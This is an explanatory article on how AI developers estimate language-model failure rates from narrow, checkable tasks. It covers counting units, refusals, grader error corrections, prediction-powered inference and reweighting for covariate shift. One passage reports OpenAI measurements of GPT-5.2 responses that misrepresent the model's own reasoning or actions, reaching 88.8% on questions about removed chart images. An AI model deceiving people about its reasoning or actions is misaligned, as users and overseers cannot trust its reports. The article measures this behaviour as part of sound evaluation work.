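# Estimating failure rates in open-ended use from narrow, checkable tasks

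## Failure rates, proxy tasks and the claims drawn from them

People ask large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to summarize contracts, explain symptoms, repair programs and settle arguments about football. Some of the replies are wrong, and developers, customers and regulators want to know how many. Nobody can check every reply, and for many requests nobody could specify a correct reply in advance. Developers therefore count failures on a few tasks that are easy to check and draw conclusions about everything else, but the evidence supports only some of those conclusions.

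A *failure rate* is the share of units in a stated population that a fixed grader marks as failures. The units may be single factual claims, whole responses or whole conversations. The *grader* is the person, program or model that decides whether a unit is a failure. The *proxy task* is the narrow task used to count failures, and the *target use* is the wider use that someone wants to make a claim about.

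### Why developers count failures on narrow tasks

Summarizing a supplied document is a common proxy task for factual errors, because the grader can check whether the document supports each statement in the summary. Most requests come with no such document. Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) based their classification in *HalluLens*, a set of tests for "hallucinations" (statements that a model makes without support), on this difference. They call a hallucination intrinsic when the output conflicts with the input or adds things that the input does not contain, and they consider such cases easy to verify. An extrinsic hallucination conflicts with the text on which the model trained, and the evidence could be anywhere in that enormous body of writing. They observe that most of today's generation tasks are of this second kind, with only an instruction and nothing else to check against.

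To test for extrinsic hallucination, Bang and colleagues had to restrict the questions they asked the model. They drew questions from Wikipedia, assuming that most advanced models have trained on it, and they asked about things that do not exist, where the right response is to decline. Both methods give the grader a standard for checking the answer. When a person asks whether to leave a job, the reply is *open-ended output*, with no closed list of correct answers, so a grader cannot find failures by matching it against a key.

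### What a failure rate belongs to

A model's failure rate depends on the population of inputs, the grader and the unit of counting, as well as on the model itself.

The choice of inputs alone can greatly change a model's measured failure rate. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the test report for its model GPT-5.2, contains several measurements of what OpenAI calls deception, meaning responses that misrepresent the model's own reasoning or actions. In a large sample of real traffic, GPT-5.2 Thinking, the version that reasons at length before it answers, was deceptive 1.6% of the time. OpenAI also asked it about charts after removing the images. The rate was then 88.8% when the prompt set a strict answer format, such as "only output an integer", and 54% when the format requirement was lenient. The images were missing in both of these tests, so the difference of almost 35 points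 came from the formatting instruction.

Developers often pick hard inputs because a test that every model passes is of no use for comparing them. OpenAI warns that error rates on its set of difficult conversations do not represent average traffic. For a test of gender stereotypes, it chose prompts to be about ten times harder than ordinary use, so it divides the measured result by ten and reports the quotient as the expected rate. This division is already an inference from a proxy task to a target use, and it uses one round factor to account for every difference between the two.

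Graders make mistakes (OpenAI's automatic grader for GPT-5 agreed with human checkers on 75% of claims), but they also differ in what they compare the output with. Bang and colleagues describe a model whose training data ended in September 2023. Asked late in 2024 about the latest Summer Olympics, it names Tokyo. A grader with web access would mark this as an error, but it isn't a hallucination under Bang and colleagues' definition, because the answer agrees with what the model learned. A true answer can also count as a hallucination. If a supplied document says the 2024 Games were held on Mars and the model answers "Paris", that is an intrinsic hallucination because it contradicts the document.

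### Claims, responses and conversations

The unit of counting causes the most confusion because reports often leave it out. For the GPT-5.2 card, OpenAI ran the model on prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations and used another model with web access to search the responses for factual errors. OpenAI computed the percentage of claims, pooled across all responses, that contain a factual error, and the percentage of responses that contain at least one *major* factual error. The card plots these rates in charts, and Lyubimova, writing for the news site AIgazine, gives them for GPT-5.2 Thinking as 0.8% of claims and 5.8% of responses.

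techboyis' *OpenAI launches GPT-5.2, claiming it hallucinates less* (2025), a repost of a Mashable article, also gives the second value, 5.8%, for the model with web browsing, but calls it simply the "hallucination rate", although the 0.8% figure comes from the same test. OpenAI's launch announcement, *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025), reports that 93.9% of answers were without errors with search on and at the highest reasoning setting, which implies a slightly different error rate of 6.1%. For the previous model, GPT-5.1 Thinking, the announcement implies 8.8%, exactly the figure Lyubimova gives for responses with a major error, so "without errors" in the announcement probably means without major errors.

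How can 0.8% and 5.8% both be right? OpenAI explains that most responses contain many claims, so a response has many chances to go wrong. Suppose that every claim is wrong with probability *p*, independently of the others, and that each response makes *n* claims. The chance that a response contains at least one wrong claim is then

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

With *p* = 0.008, this equals 0.058 when *n* is about 7.4, so the two rates would be consistent if each response contained a little over seven claims.

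The figure of 7.4 claims per response is not a measurement, because it assumes that the two rates count the same errors and that errors are independent. The first rate includes minor errors and the second leaves them out. If only half of the wrong claims were major, the same calculation would give about 15 claims per response. Independence is also doubtful, because a model that misidentifies a person in its first sentence will probably get the birthplace and career wrong too. We can calculate a minimum without assuming independence. Among 1,000 responses, 58 have a major error, so there are at least 58 wrong claims. If 0.8% of all claims are wrong, there must be at least 7,250 claims, or 7.25 per response. The estimate of 7.4 is so close to this minimum that it can be right only if nearly every error is major and nearly every one occurs in a different response.

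The figures for an earlier model, GPT-5 Thinking, allow a check. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) states that the claim rate covers minor and major errors, while the response rate covers only major ones. Its chart *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* gives error rates of 4.5% of claims and 4.8% of responses, with 7.2 correct claims per response, or about 7.5 claims in all. If errors were independent, about 29% of responses should contain an error of some size, six times the reported share with a major one. Either most of the errors were minor (about six in seven, if independence held) or the wrong claims were concentrated in a few responses. The averages are not enough to tell which. The ratio between the two rates also varies by model. On the same chart, OpenAI's older model o3 has 12.7% of claims wrong and 22.0% of responses with a major error, a ratio of 1.7,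 while the two rates are nearly equal for GPT-5 Thinking. A factor taken from one model therefore cannot be used to convert another model's claim rate into a response rate.

Lyubimova also reports GPT-5 Thinking's values from the December 2025 card, which are 1.1% of claims and 7.3% of responses. In August, the same model's values were 4.5% and 4.8%. OpenAI says that it retests older models in their latest versions and that values may vary slightly from those published at launch. However, the claim rate fell to about a quarter of its August value while the response rate rose by about half, and an improved model should have lowered both. The prompts, the grader or the rule for splitting a response into claims had probably changed. Comparing the new model's 0.8% of claims with the 4.5% from August would suggest a more than fivefold improvement, whereas the improvement within the December card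 is from 1.1% to 0.8%.

A conversation is a larger unit than a response. Suppose each conversation has five responses, and 5.8% of responses contain a major error. If the errors are independent, 26% of conversations contain at least one. If the errors are concentrated in the same few conversations, the share can be as low as 5.8%, and if no conversation contains more than one, it is 29%. Companies publish the conversation rate least often, though it matters to anyone who relies on everything said in a long exchange.

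### Refusals and the denominator

Whoever computes a failure rate must also decide whether to count refusals. Vectara, a company that ranks models by how often their summaries depart from the source, computes its rate only over the articles a model summarized. A model could therefore lower its rate by refusing difficult articles, so Vectara also publishes the share of articles each model answered.

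The effect is large on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* divides responses into correct answers, errors and abstentions, and reports that GPT-5 Thinking Mini abstained on 52% of the questions while the older o4-mini abstained on 1%. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, uses a different denominator. On its *All evaluations* results page, the "hallucination rate" for its own question set is the number of wrong answers divided by all responses that were not correct, including refusals. The table shows three rates calculated from the SimpleQA results in the GPT-5 card, which OpenAI obtained without web access.

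| | GPT-5 Thinking | GPT-5 Thinking Mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 55% | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 40% | 26% | 75% |
| No answer | 5% | 52% | 1% |
| Wrong, out of all questions | 40% | 26% | 75% |
| Wrong, out of questions answered | 42% | 54% | 76% |
| Wrong, out of responses not correct | 89% | 33% | 99% |

The small GPT-5 model fails less often than the large one when failures are counted over all questions, but more often when they are counted over only the questions each model chose to answer. With Artificial Analysis's denominator, the small model is ahead again, by 56 points. All three rates are calculated correctly, but they measure different things. Someone deciding whether to trust an answer they have received needs the rate over questions answered. The rate over all questions shows how much false information a service puts into circulation per thousand questions. Artificial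 Analysis's rate measures only how a model behaves when it does not have the right answer.

### The operational profile

Software engineers faced a version of this problem long before language models existed. Users of a large program run some of its thousands of functions all day and others once a year, so a tester who tries each function equally often will get a failure rate that doesn't match what users experience. John Musa, an engineer at AT&T Bell Laboratories, developed what became the standard remedy in software reliability engineering, the *operational profile*, which lists the kinds of use and the share of real use each makes up. Testers who draw their test cases in those proportions can estimate the failure rate in the field.

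If *w* is the share of one kind of use and *r* is the failure rate within it, the overall rate *R* is the weighted sum

*R* = *w*₁*r*₁ + *w*₂*r*₂ + … + *w*ₖ*r*ₖ.

Usage shares and failure rates must refer to the same unit. Combining a usage profile that counts conversations with a failure rate that counts claims requires knowing how many claims a conversation contains and how the errors cluster.

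An invented assistant will serve as the running example. It handles 10 million conversations a month, with the following profile.

| Kind of use | Share | Conversations a month |
|---|---|---|
| Summarizing supplied documents | 20% | 2.0 million |
| Factual questions | 35% | 3.5 million |
| Code | 25% | 2.5 million |
| Advice | 15% | 1.5 million |
| Anything else | 5% | 0.5 million |

Its maker has tested 1,000 summaries, and the grader flagged 30 of them. The failure rate on the proxy task is 3%, the unit is the response, and the population is whatever documents the maker used. If those documents resemble the ones users supply, and each summarizing conversation produces one summary, the maker should expect the same grader to flag about 60,000 summaries a month.

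The test doesn't measure failures in the other 8 million conversations. Summaries contribute 0.20 × 3%, or 0.6 percentage points, to the overall failure rate. The rates for the other four uses could each be anything from zero to 100%, so the overall rate is between 0.6% and 80.6%. To narrow that range, the maker needs more data or an assumption that connects the other uses to summarizing. The last row of the profile poses a further problem, because nobody has described its half a million conversations a month well enough to write a test for them.

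### Five kinds of claim

How much more evidence the maker needs depends on the claim it wants to publish. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, argue that evidence has to support the particular claim an institution relies on, and that test accuracy alone does not establish this. One of their examples is a system that detects a diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. Good results against the judgment of eye doctors support the claim that it detects the disease in such photographs, but do not yet support using it to decide on referrals in a given clinic. They use "external validity" to mean whether the support extends to the people, circumstances, time periods and workflows in which the system will operate.

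Claims about failure rates come in five kinds, which the assistant's maker might put as follows, from the easiest to support to the hardest:

1. **Which of two models fails more.** "The new version makes fewer errors than the old one."
2. **Whether a rate will rise or fall.** "After the release, users will meet fewer errors than they do now."
3. **What the rate is.** "About 2% of conversations will contain an error."
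4. **An upper bound on the rate.** "No more than 3% of conversations will contain an error."
5. **The absence of a kind of failure.** "The assistant does not invent drug doses."

Comparing two models' failure rates is easier than estimating either rate, because both models can be given the same inputs and the same grader. If the grader misses a third of the errors from each model, both measured rates will be too low, but their order will still be right. That order may not hold for a population that wasn't tested. OpenAI found that deception in real traffic fell from 7.7% with GPT-5.1 Thinking to 1.6% with GPT-5.2 Thinking, but rose from 34.3% to 88.8% on questions about missing charts with a strict answer format.

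A forecast of the direction of change compares the old model in past use with the new model in future use, and users may ask for different things once they have the new model. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes forecasts of this kind, made by having unreleased models write new responses to past conversations. OpenAI judged the exercise by three standards: whether its list of bad behaviors had missed an important one, whether each forecast had the direction right, and whether the forecast rate was close to the rate observed after release. It regards the third as the most demanding. For example, if errors fall from 4% of conversations to 2%, a forecast of 3% has the direction right but overstates the rate by half. OpenAI's median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, which for a behavior that occurs 10 times in 100,000 means an estimate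 of 15 or of about 7.

Upper bounds rank above rates only when they are tight enough to be useful. The 80.6% above is an upper bound, and it required only the test of summaries and the profile. A bound of 3% would require more evidence. An estimate of the rate can err in either direction, and errors from different causes may partly cancel. A bound has to allow at once for a lucky sample, errors the grader missed, kinds of use the test left out, and anything else that could make the estimate too low. For rare behaviors, the sample is also too small. OpenAI does not expect its method to measure anything that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. At one message per conversation, a behavior with exactly that frequency would still occur 50 times a month in the invented assistant.

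No sample, however large, can show that a failure never occurs. OpenAI notes that a run of a million samples is unlikely to turn up a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations; the chance of seeing it at all is about 10%. The invented assistant would produce that failure about once a month. Graders also look only for the kinds of failure that somebody has thought to define, so a clean result doesn't rule out other kinds. Good support for a claim that a failure never occurs usually comes from how the system is built. For example, an assistant with no connection to a payment system cannot send money, whatever its failure rate on summaries.

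## Measuring the failure rate on the proxy task

The maker of the invented assistant has one measurement. Its grader flagged 30 of 1,000 summaries, or 3%. Before applying that rate to any other use, the maker needs to know how much the count could vary by chance and how many of the flags are correct.

### Sampling error

Another 1,000 summaries from the same source might have produced 24 flags, or 38. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty. Over many repeated tests, 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true rate. The textbook interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the measured rate *p*, where the standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) for *n* summaries. For 30 flags in 1,000, the interval runs from 1.9% to 4.1%.

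That version assumes that the measured rate follows a bell curve, which is a poor assumption in small samples and for rates near zero. If the grader flagged nothing, the interval would shrink to a single point at 0%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests of 3 to 100 questions and counted how often each type of interval contained the true value. With 100 questions, the textbook intervals labelled 95% did so 92.5% of the time. One of the replacements they recommend is the Wilson interval, which standard statistical software can compute:

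( *p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²) ) / (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96 for 95%.

The interval for the assistant runs from 2.1% to 4.3%, or between 42,000 and 85,000 flags on 2 million summaries a month. It accounts only for sampling error, not for any differences between the test documents and users' documents or any mistakes by the grader.

### Several summaries of one document

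The calculation also treats the 1,000 summaries as independent. Suppose the maker used only 200 documents and had the model summarize each one five times. A document with a confusing table may trip the model every time, so a fifth summary of it is less informative than a first summary of a new document. Statisticians measure the loss with the *design effect*. For *m* summaries per document and a correlation *ρ* between the results for the same document, it is

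1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*.

With five summaries per document and a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 2.2, so the 1,000 summaries are equivalent to about 455 independent ones. The Wilson interval widens to 1.8% to 5.0%. Producing more summaries of the same documents would help very little, because at this correlation 200 documents can never yield the equivalent of more than 667 independent summaries (200/0.3).

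A correlation of 0.3 is realistic for some tests. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, compared clustered and unclustered standard errors for Anthropic's models. On MGSM, which has 250 school mathematics problems in ten languages each, the clustered standard error was 1.88 times the unclustered one, which implies a correlation of about 0.28. The ratio was 1.10 on the reading test RACE-H and 3.05 on another reading test, DROP. Because the ratio varies so much between tests, the maker should estimate the effect from its own results. A simple way is to draw whole documents at random with replacement, keep all the summaries of each, recompute the rate, and repeat this thousands of times to see how much the rate varies. The software library *evalci* (2026) implements this method. The calculations below assume one summary per document.

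### Correcting for the grader's mistakes

A grader can miss bad summaries, which lowers the count, or flag good ones, which raises it. Its *sensitivity* is the share of bad summaries that it flags, and its *specificity* is the share of good summaries that it passes. If *r* is the true failure rate, then

flagged rate = *r* × sensitivity + (1 − *r*) × (1 − specificity).

Solving for *r* gives a correction that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

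true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Suppose the assistant's grader has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99%. The flagged rate of 3.0% then corrects to 0.02/0.79, or about 2.5%. This means about 25 of the 1,000 summaries are bad. The grader catches 20 of them, misses 5, and wrongly flags 10 good ones. With a specificity of 97%, the corrected rate is zero, because the grader would flag 30 of 1,000 flawless summaries, so all the flags could be false alarms.

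Nearly all the summaries are good, so a one-percentage-point change in the grader's specificity affects the corrected failure rate far more than the same change in its sensitivity. The table gives the corrected rate when the grader flags 3.0% of summaries.

| | Specificity 97% | 98% | 99% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity 60% | 0% | 1.7% | 3.4% | 5.0% |
| Sensitivity 80% | 0% | 1.3% | 2.5% | 3.8% |
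| Sensitivity 100% | 0% | 1.0% | 2.0% | 3.0% |

Few developers know their grader's specificity to within a percentage point. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applied the correction to a classifier that looked for similar pairs of items in different reviews of the same scientific paper. On pairs with known answers, the classifier recognized 61 of 70 similar pairs and correctly passed 91 of 94 dissimilar ones, a specificity of 96.8%. The study therefore set the corrected rate to zero whenever the classifier flagged fewer than 3.2% of pairs. Under that rule, the assistant's 3.0% would be corrected to zero. But 94 pairs are too few to estimate the threshold precisely, since the Wilson interval for 91 out of 94 runs from 91% to 99%.

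*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) adapts the correction to AI graders and gives a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty in sensitivity and specificity. It also shows how to divide a fixed number of human labels between good and bad outputs. If the assistant's maker can collect 300 labels, the rule assigns about 264 to good summaries and 36 to bad ones. The confidence interval around the 2.5% estimate then runs from roughly 0.5% to 4.6%, compared with 1.2% to 3.9% if the maker knew the sensitivity and specificity exactly.

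At a true failure rate of 2.5%, people would have to read about 1,400 randomly chosen summaries to find those 36 bad ones, and a maker with 1,400 human verdicts could estimate the rate by counting the failures among them. It takes less work to use bad summaries from an existing dataset, or to make them by planting errors in good ones. The correction then depends on the grader catching these errors as often as it catches the model's own.

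### Combining machine labels with human ones

*Prediction-powered inference* avoids estimating sensitivity and specificity at all. The method, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) set out in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, needs a large sample that only the machine has graded and a smaller one that both the machine and people have graded. The small sample shows how far the machine's rate is off on average, and the estimator subtracts that error from the machine's rate on the large sample:

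estimate = flagged rate in the large sample − (flagged rate in the small sample − human failure rate in the small sample).

Suppose people check the assistant's original 1,000 summaries, a random sample of its output. They uphold 20 of the grader's 30 flags and find 5 bad summaries that it passed, so the failure rate by their count is 2.5%, and the grader's rate of 3.0% is 0.5 percentage points too high. The maker then runs the grader alone on 20,000 further summaries, and it flags 3.0% of them. The corrected estimate is 3.0% − 0.5% = 2.5%. If the grader had flagged 3.4% of the larger sample, the estimate would have been 2.9%.

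The human labels alone also give 2.5%, so the gain is in precision. The 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus

1.96 × √(variance of the grader's error / *n* + variance of the grader's flags / *N*),

where *n* is the size of the human-checked sample and *N* the size of the machine-graded one. For the assistant it runs from 1.7% to 3.3%, compared with 1.5% to 3.5% from the same textbook method on the human labels alone. The 20,000 machine labels are worth about 480 extra human checks.

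That is a small improvement, and a worse grader would make the estimate less precise. The variance of the grader's error depends on how often the grader and the humans disagree. In this example, they disagree 15 times in 1,000, compared with 25 actual failures. At a specificity of 97%, they would disagree about 34 times, and the combined interval would be wider than the one from human labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) addresses this by weighting the machine labels by how well they predict the human ones. For the assistant's original grader, the best weight is about 0.63, which reduces the margin from 0.8 points to 0.7.

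Chen, Lu and colleagues proved in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) that prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance than the Rogan-Gladen correction in large samples. Their proof assumes that the human-checked outputs are a random part of the whole. When they are not, prediction-powered inference can be badly wrong. For example, the maker might assemble a human-checked set in which half the summaries are bad, to test the grader thoroughly. A grader with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99% would flag 40.5% of that set, which is 9.5 points too low. Prediction-powered inference would add those 9.5 points to the 3.0% flagged among ordinary summaries, giving an estimate of 12.5%. The Rogan-Gladen formula would still give 2.5%, because sensitivity and specificity do not depend on the mix of good and bad summaries. Lee and colleagues compared five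 methods in simulations and found that only the Rogan-Gladen estimate stayed unbiased when the failure rate differed between the two samples but the grader's behavior did not.

Prediction-powered inference also requires that nobody has adjusted the grader to fit the human labels used for the correction. A developer who rewrites the grader's instructions until it matches 500 human verdicts will find that it makes few errors on those 500 outputs and more on others. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) tuned its grader's instructions on 540 hand-labelled outputs and took the usual precaution of keeping another 108 aside to check the grader.

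Both corrections treat the human labels as correct, but people make mistakes too. In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash on two older sets of summaries with human labels. Each model agreed with the labels 86% to 89% of the time. Two of the researchers then reviewed cases where the two models and the label did not all agree. When both models contradicted the label, the reviewers sided with the models in 71% of cases on one set and 87% on the other. The reviewers could see the models' explanations, which may have swayed them, but this is unlikely to account for all of the reversals. For a failure rate of 2.5%, wrong labels on even one summary in a hundred would be a serious problem.

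### How accurate automatic graders are

Most published measurements are well below the 80% sensitivity and 99% specificity in the example. Many use *balanced accuracy*, the average of sensitivity and specificity, which is 50% for random guessing.

*FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024) tests automatic graders on 660 summaries, produced by ten language models that each summarized the same 66 passages. Eleven annotators, most of them specialists in detecting hallucinations, marked the unsupported text in the summaries. The best grader, GPT-4-Turbo, reached a balanced accuracy of 58%, and GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 45%, below the 50% expected from guessing. Bao and colleagues chose passages whose summaries five popular graders disagreed about, and they warn that the results hold only for such hard cases. *FaithBench* therefore shows where graders fail, but its results cannot be used to estimate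 graders' sensitivity and specificity on ordinary summaries.

Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, tested graders more broadly, on four sets of summaries including FaithBench. Every existing grader averaged below 78%. They then built FaithJudge, which gives the grading model other summaries of the same article, with the errors people marked in them. With OpenAI's o3-mini as the grading model, FaithJudge reached 84% on FaithBench, excluding summaries that annotators considered borderline or harmless. It flagged 322 of 396 bad summaries (81% sensitivity) and passed 176 of 203 good ones (87% specificity).

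A grader with that specificity would flag about 130 of 1,000 flawless summaries, so it could not measure a rate of 3%. Its specificity should be higher on ordinary summaries, which contain fewer borderline statements, but someone would have to measure it. FaithJudge also needs human notes on the article being summarized, so it works on a fixed test set but not on documents that users upload.

These graders date from 2024 and early 2025, but newer ones still disagree widely. *Reliability Gated Multi-Teacher Distillation for Low Resource Abstractive Summarization* (2026) used two models to check the same 1,000 summaries for hallucinations. GPT-5.2 flagged none and Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged 25.5%. The assistant's maker could have published either figure, depending on which model it used as the grader.

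In *Averaging Bias* (2026), a person labelled 492 sentences from 100 summaries. The most accurate AI grader, Qwen3-32B, disagreed with that person on 10% to 14% of the sentences, depending on the dataset, and the least accurate on up to 29%. The error rate also depends on whether it is counted per sentence or per summary. A grader that mislabels 10% of sentences would make at least one mistake in 41% of five-sentence summaries if its errors were independent.

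Overall agreement with people, the figure that developers most often report, can hide all of this. When 3% of outputs are bad, a grader that never flags anything agrees with people 97% of the time. The graders in HALoGEN, another set of hallucination tests, have 91% agreement, which is too low to measure a 3% rate accurately. In *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026), for example, two AI graders and human annotators judged 130 short texts for faithfulness. The humans rejected only eight of the texts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also rejected six of those and GPT-5 rejected one, yet their overall agreement with the humans was similar, at 96.2% and 93.8%.

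### Whether a grader's accuracy carries over

The maker would like to check its grader once, on summaries, and then use it to grade answers, code and advice. How well this works depends on what the grader can compare the output with.

Grading is easiest when there is a reference answer. In *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?* (2026), two people and Gemini 2.5 Flash each compared 400 short responses with the datasets' reference answers. The model agreed with each person about as closely as the two people agreed with each other, with scores of at least 0.93 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. We can infer little from this result about how the same model would grade a summary, let alone a page of advice.

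A grader's accuracy also seems fairly stable across tasks that come with a source text. Tamber and colleagues tested FaithJudge on summaries, answers to questions about supplied passages, and business descriptions written from structured data, all from the RAGTruth dataset. Its balanced accuracy was 85% on each. However, it always had human notes on the same sources. Without them, the same grading model scored 80% on the summaries, 82% on the answers and 75% on the business descriptions.

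A grader that works on one dataset can fail on another. In *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics*, Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared six types of hallucination measure with human labels, as part of a study covering four datasets and 37 language models. Critic, a classifier trained on dialogue, scored 0.83 on one set of conversations and 0.49 on another, where guessing would score at least 0.50. GPT-4 was the most dependable grader, but its scores still ranged from 0.66 to 0.84. Two of the measures labelled every response in two of the sets a hallucination, and they appeared to work because most of those responses were hallucinations.

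The most worrying evidence is that a grader's accuracy can depend on both the subject and the model being graded. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had AI graders mark answers by two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, to exam questions with known answers. Fiedler measured each grader's quality as sensitivity plus specificity minus one, the denominator of the Rogan-Gladen formula, which is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for a useless one. On mathematics, the grader Gemma 4 31B scored 0.64 for Gemma 3's answers and 0.67 for Qwen's, but on biology it scored 0.18 for Gemma 3's and 0.53 for Qwen's.

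A grader that marks one model much more accurately than another can reverse a comparison between them. Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen on biology, but when Fiedler corrected both models' results with one shared estimate of the grader's accuracy, Gemma 3 appeared to be 22 points less accurate (95% interval 12 to 34). Prediction-powered inference with separate human labels for each model got the order right but estimated Gemma 3's lead at about 14 points. Using the same grader on two models therefore preserves their order only if it makes mistakes at similar rates on both. Fiedler advises developers to report the grader's sensitivity and specificity for each model, with confidence intervals, and to make weaker claims when these are low or differ between models.

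For the assistant, this means collecting a separate set of human labels for each kind of use, and new ones when the model changes. Suppose the maker skips this step, and the grader's specificity is 95% on factual questions instead of the 99% it had on summaries. At one response per conversation, the grader would flag up to 175,000 good answers a month among 3.5 million, while the maker would expect no more than 35,000. If the maker corrected for false alarms using the specificity from summaries, it would estimate a failure rate of about 5% even if every answer were right.

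Advice is harder still, because the human labels may not be stable enough to check a grader against. Even with the source passage in front of them, the FaithBench annotators sometimes agreed no better than chance in the first round, and their agreement rose only after they discussed their differences. The maker therefore has to measure how well people agree on whether a reply about leaving a job was a failure before it measures how well a grader agrees with them.

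## The assumptions that let a rate carry over to other uses

Human checks put the assistant's failure rate at 2.5% of the test summaries. That figure applies to the test documents and the setup in which the maker ran the model. The rate in real use can differ because users may send other inputs, and because the assistant may be more or less likely to fail on the same input.

### Different inputs and different behavior

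Let *t*(*x*) be the share of the test that consists of input *x*, and *u*(*x*) its share of real use. Let *f*(*x*) be the chance that the assistant fails on *x* in the test, and *g*(*x*) the chance that it fails on *x* in real use. Each failure rate is an average of these chances:

test rate = Σ *t*(*x*) *f*(*x*) and real rate = Σ *u*(*x*) *g*(*x*),

where Σ means the sum over all inputs. Adding and subtracting Σ *u*(*x*) *f*(*x*) splits the difference between them:

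real rate − test rate = Σ (*u*(*x*) − *t*(*x*)) *f*(*x*) + Σ *u*(*x*) (*g*(*x*) − *f*(*x*)).

The sum containing *u* − *t* is the *input gap*, and the sum containing *g* − *f* is the *behavior gap*.

Suppose the maker sorts its 1,000 test documents by length and finds 18 bad summaries among the 900 short documents and 7 among the 100 long ones. Half of the documents users upload are long. The live product also passes the earlier conversation to the model, which makes errors on long documents more common.

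| | Share of test | Share of users' documents | Failure rate in test | Failure rate in live product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short documents | 90% | 50% | 2% | 2% |
| Long documents | 10% | 50% | 7% | 9% |

Users would see a failure rate of 5.5% on summaries, 3 points above the test. The input gap is (0.5 − 0.9) × 2% + (0.5 − 0.1) × 7%, or 2 points, and the behavior gap is 0.5 × 2%, or 1 point. This split depends on which failure rates the maker uses to calculate the input gap. With the live rates instead of the test rates, the input gap is 2.8 points and the behavior gap is 0.2 points. The two splits differ because long documents are both more common and harder in the live product. Anyone who attributes a gap to either cause should therefore say which rates they used.

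Tools, standing instructions and conversation history can all create a behavior gap. So can differences in how failure is defined. For example, a lawyer may object to a missing clause when the test grader looked only for unsupported statements. The effect of the setup also varies by model. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) reports that the same scaffold (the software and instructions around a model) raised one model's score on one measure to the maximum and left another model's score unchanged. A maker that measured how its product's instructions affected last year's model would have to repeat the measurement for a new model.

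The size of the behavior gap depends partly on how the maker defines an input. If *x* is only the document, a long conversation before the upload changes the chance of failure on the same *x*. If *x* is everything the model receives, the conversation is part of the input and the behavior gap shrinks. But then hardly any real input matches a test input, because the test documents came without conversations.

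### Reweighting the test results

Suppose the behavior gap is zero, so that *g*(*x*) = *f*(*x*) for every input. Statisticians call this *covariate shift*: the mix of inputs changes, but the chance of failure on any given input does not. The real rate is then Σ *u*(*x*) *f*(*x*), and multiplying and dividing each term by *t*(*x*) gives

real rate = Σ *t*(*x*) × (*u*(*x*) / *t*(*x*)) × *f*(*x*).

This is an average over the test inputs, in which each result counts in proportion to the weight *w*(*x*) = *u*(*x*)/*t*(*x*). With *n* graded test outputs, the maker can estimate it as

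(1/*n*) Σ *w*(*x*ᵢ) *y*ᵢ,

where *y*ᵢ is 1 if output *i* is a failure and 0 if it is not. Nobody has to grade any real output. The maker only needs to know how often each kind of document occurs in real use.

In the example, a short document gets a weight of 0.5/0.9, or 0.56, and a long one a weight of 0.5/0.1, or 5. The weighted count of failures is 18 × 0.56 + 7 × 5 = 45 per 1,000, or 4.5%. This is correct if the earlier conversation has no effect, and one percentage point too low if it does. The estimate is less precise than the original because the seven failures on long documents account for 3.5 of the 4.5 points. The textbook 95% interval runs from 2.0% to 7.0%, compared with 1.5% to 3.5% before reweighting.

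Length is easy to measure, but free text has no ready-made list of categories. In *Importance Sampling is All You Need*, Shi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) converted programming prompts into numerical representations and estimated how probable each prompt was in an existing test and in a new one. They weighted each prompt by the ratio of the two probabilities. For four CodeLlama models and nine sets of programming tasks, the method predicted code-correctness scores with an average absolute error of 1.1%. That is a good result for related tasks with scores well away from zero, but an error of 1.1 percentage points would be nearly half of the assistant's 2.5%.

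The method depends on *overlap*, which means that every input that can occur in real use must have some chance of appearing in the test. If *t*(*x*) is zero and *u*(*x*) is not, computing the weight would mean dividing by zero. In practice, no error appears, because the input never comes up in the test and its weight is never computed. The formula returns a plausible number that leaves the input out. Inputs that are rare in the test have very large weights, so a few results dominate the estimate. Shi and colleagues cap extreme weights to prevent this. The cap makes the estimate more stable, but it also reduces the influence of the inputs that the test covers worst.

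Reweighting the assistant's summaries therefore cannot give an estimate for all its uses, because some of them, such as answering factual questions, never occur in the test. It can at most improve the estimate for conversations that ask for summaries.

### Two upper bounds

A maker who doesn't know the weights may still know a limit on them. If no input is more than *B* times as common in real use as in the test, then *u*(*x*) ≤ *B* × *t*(*x*) for every *x*, and so, under covariate shift,

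real rate = Σ *u*(*x*) *f*(*x*) ≤ *B* × Σ *t*(*x*) *f*(*x*) = *B* × test rate.

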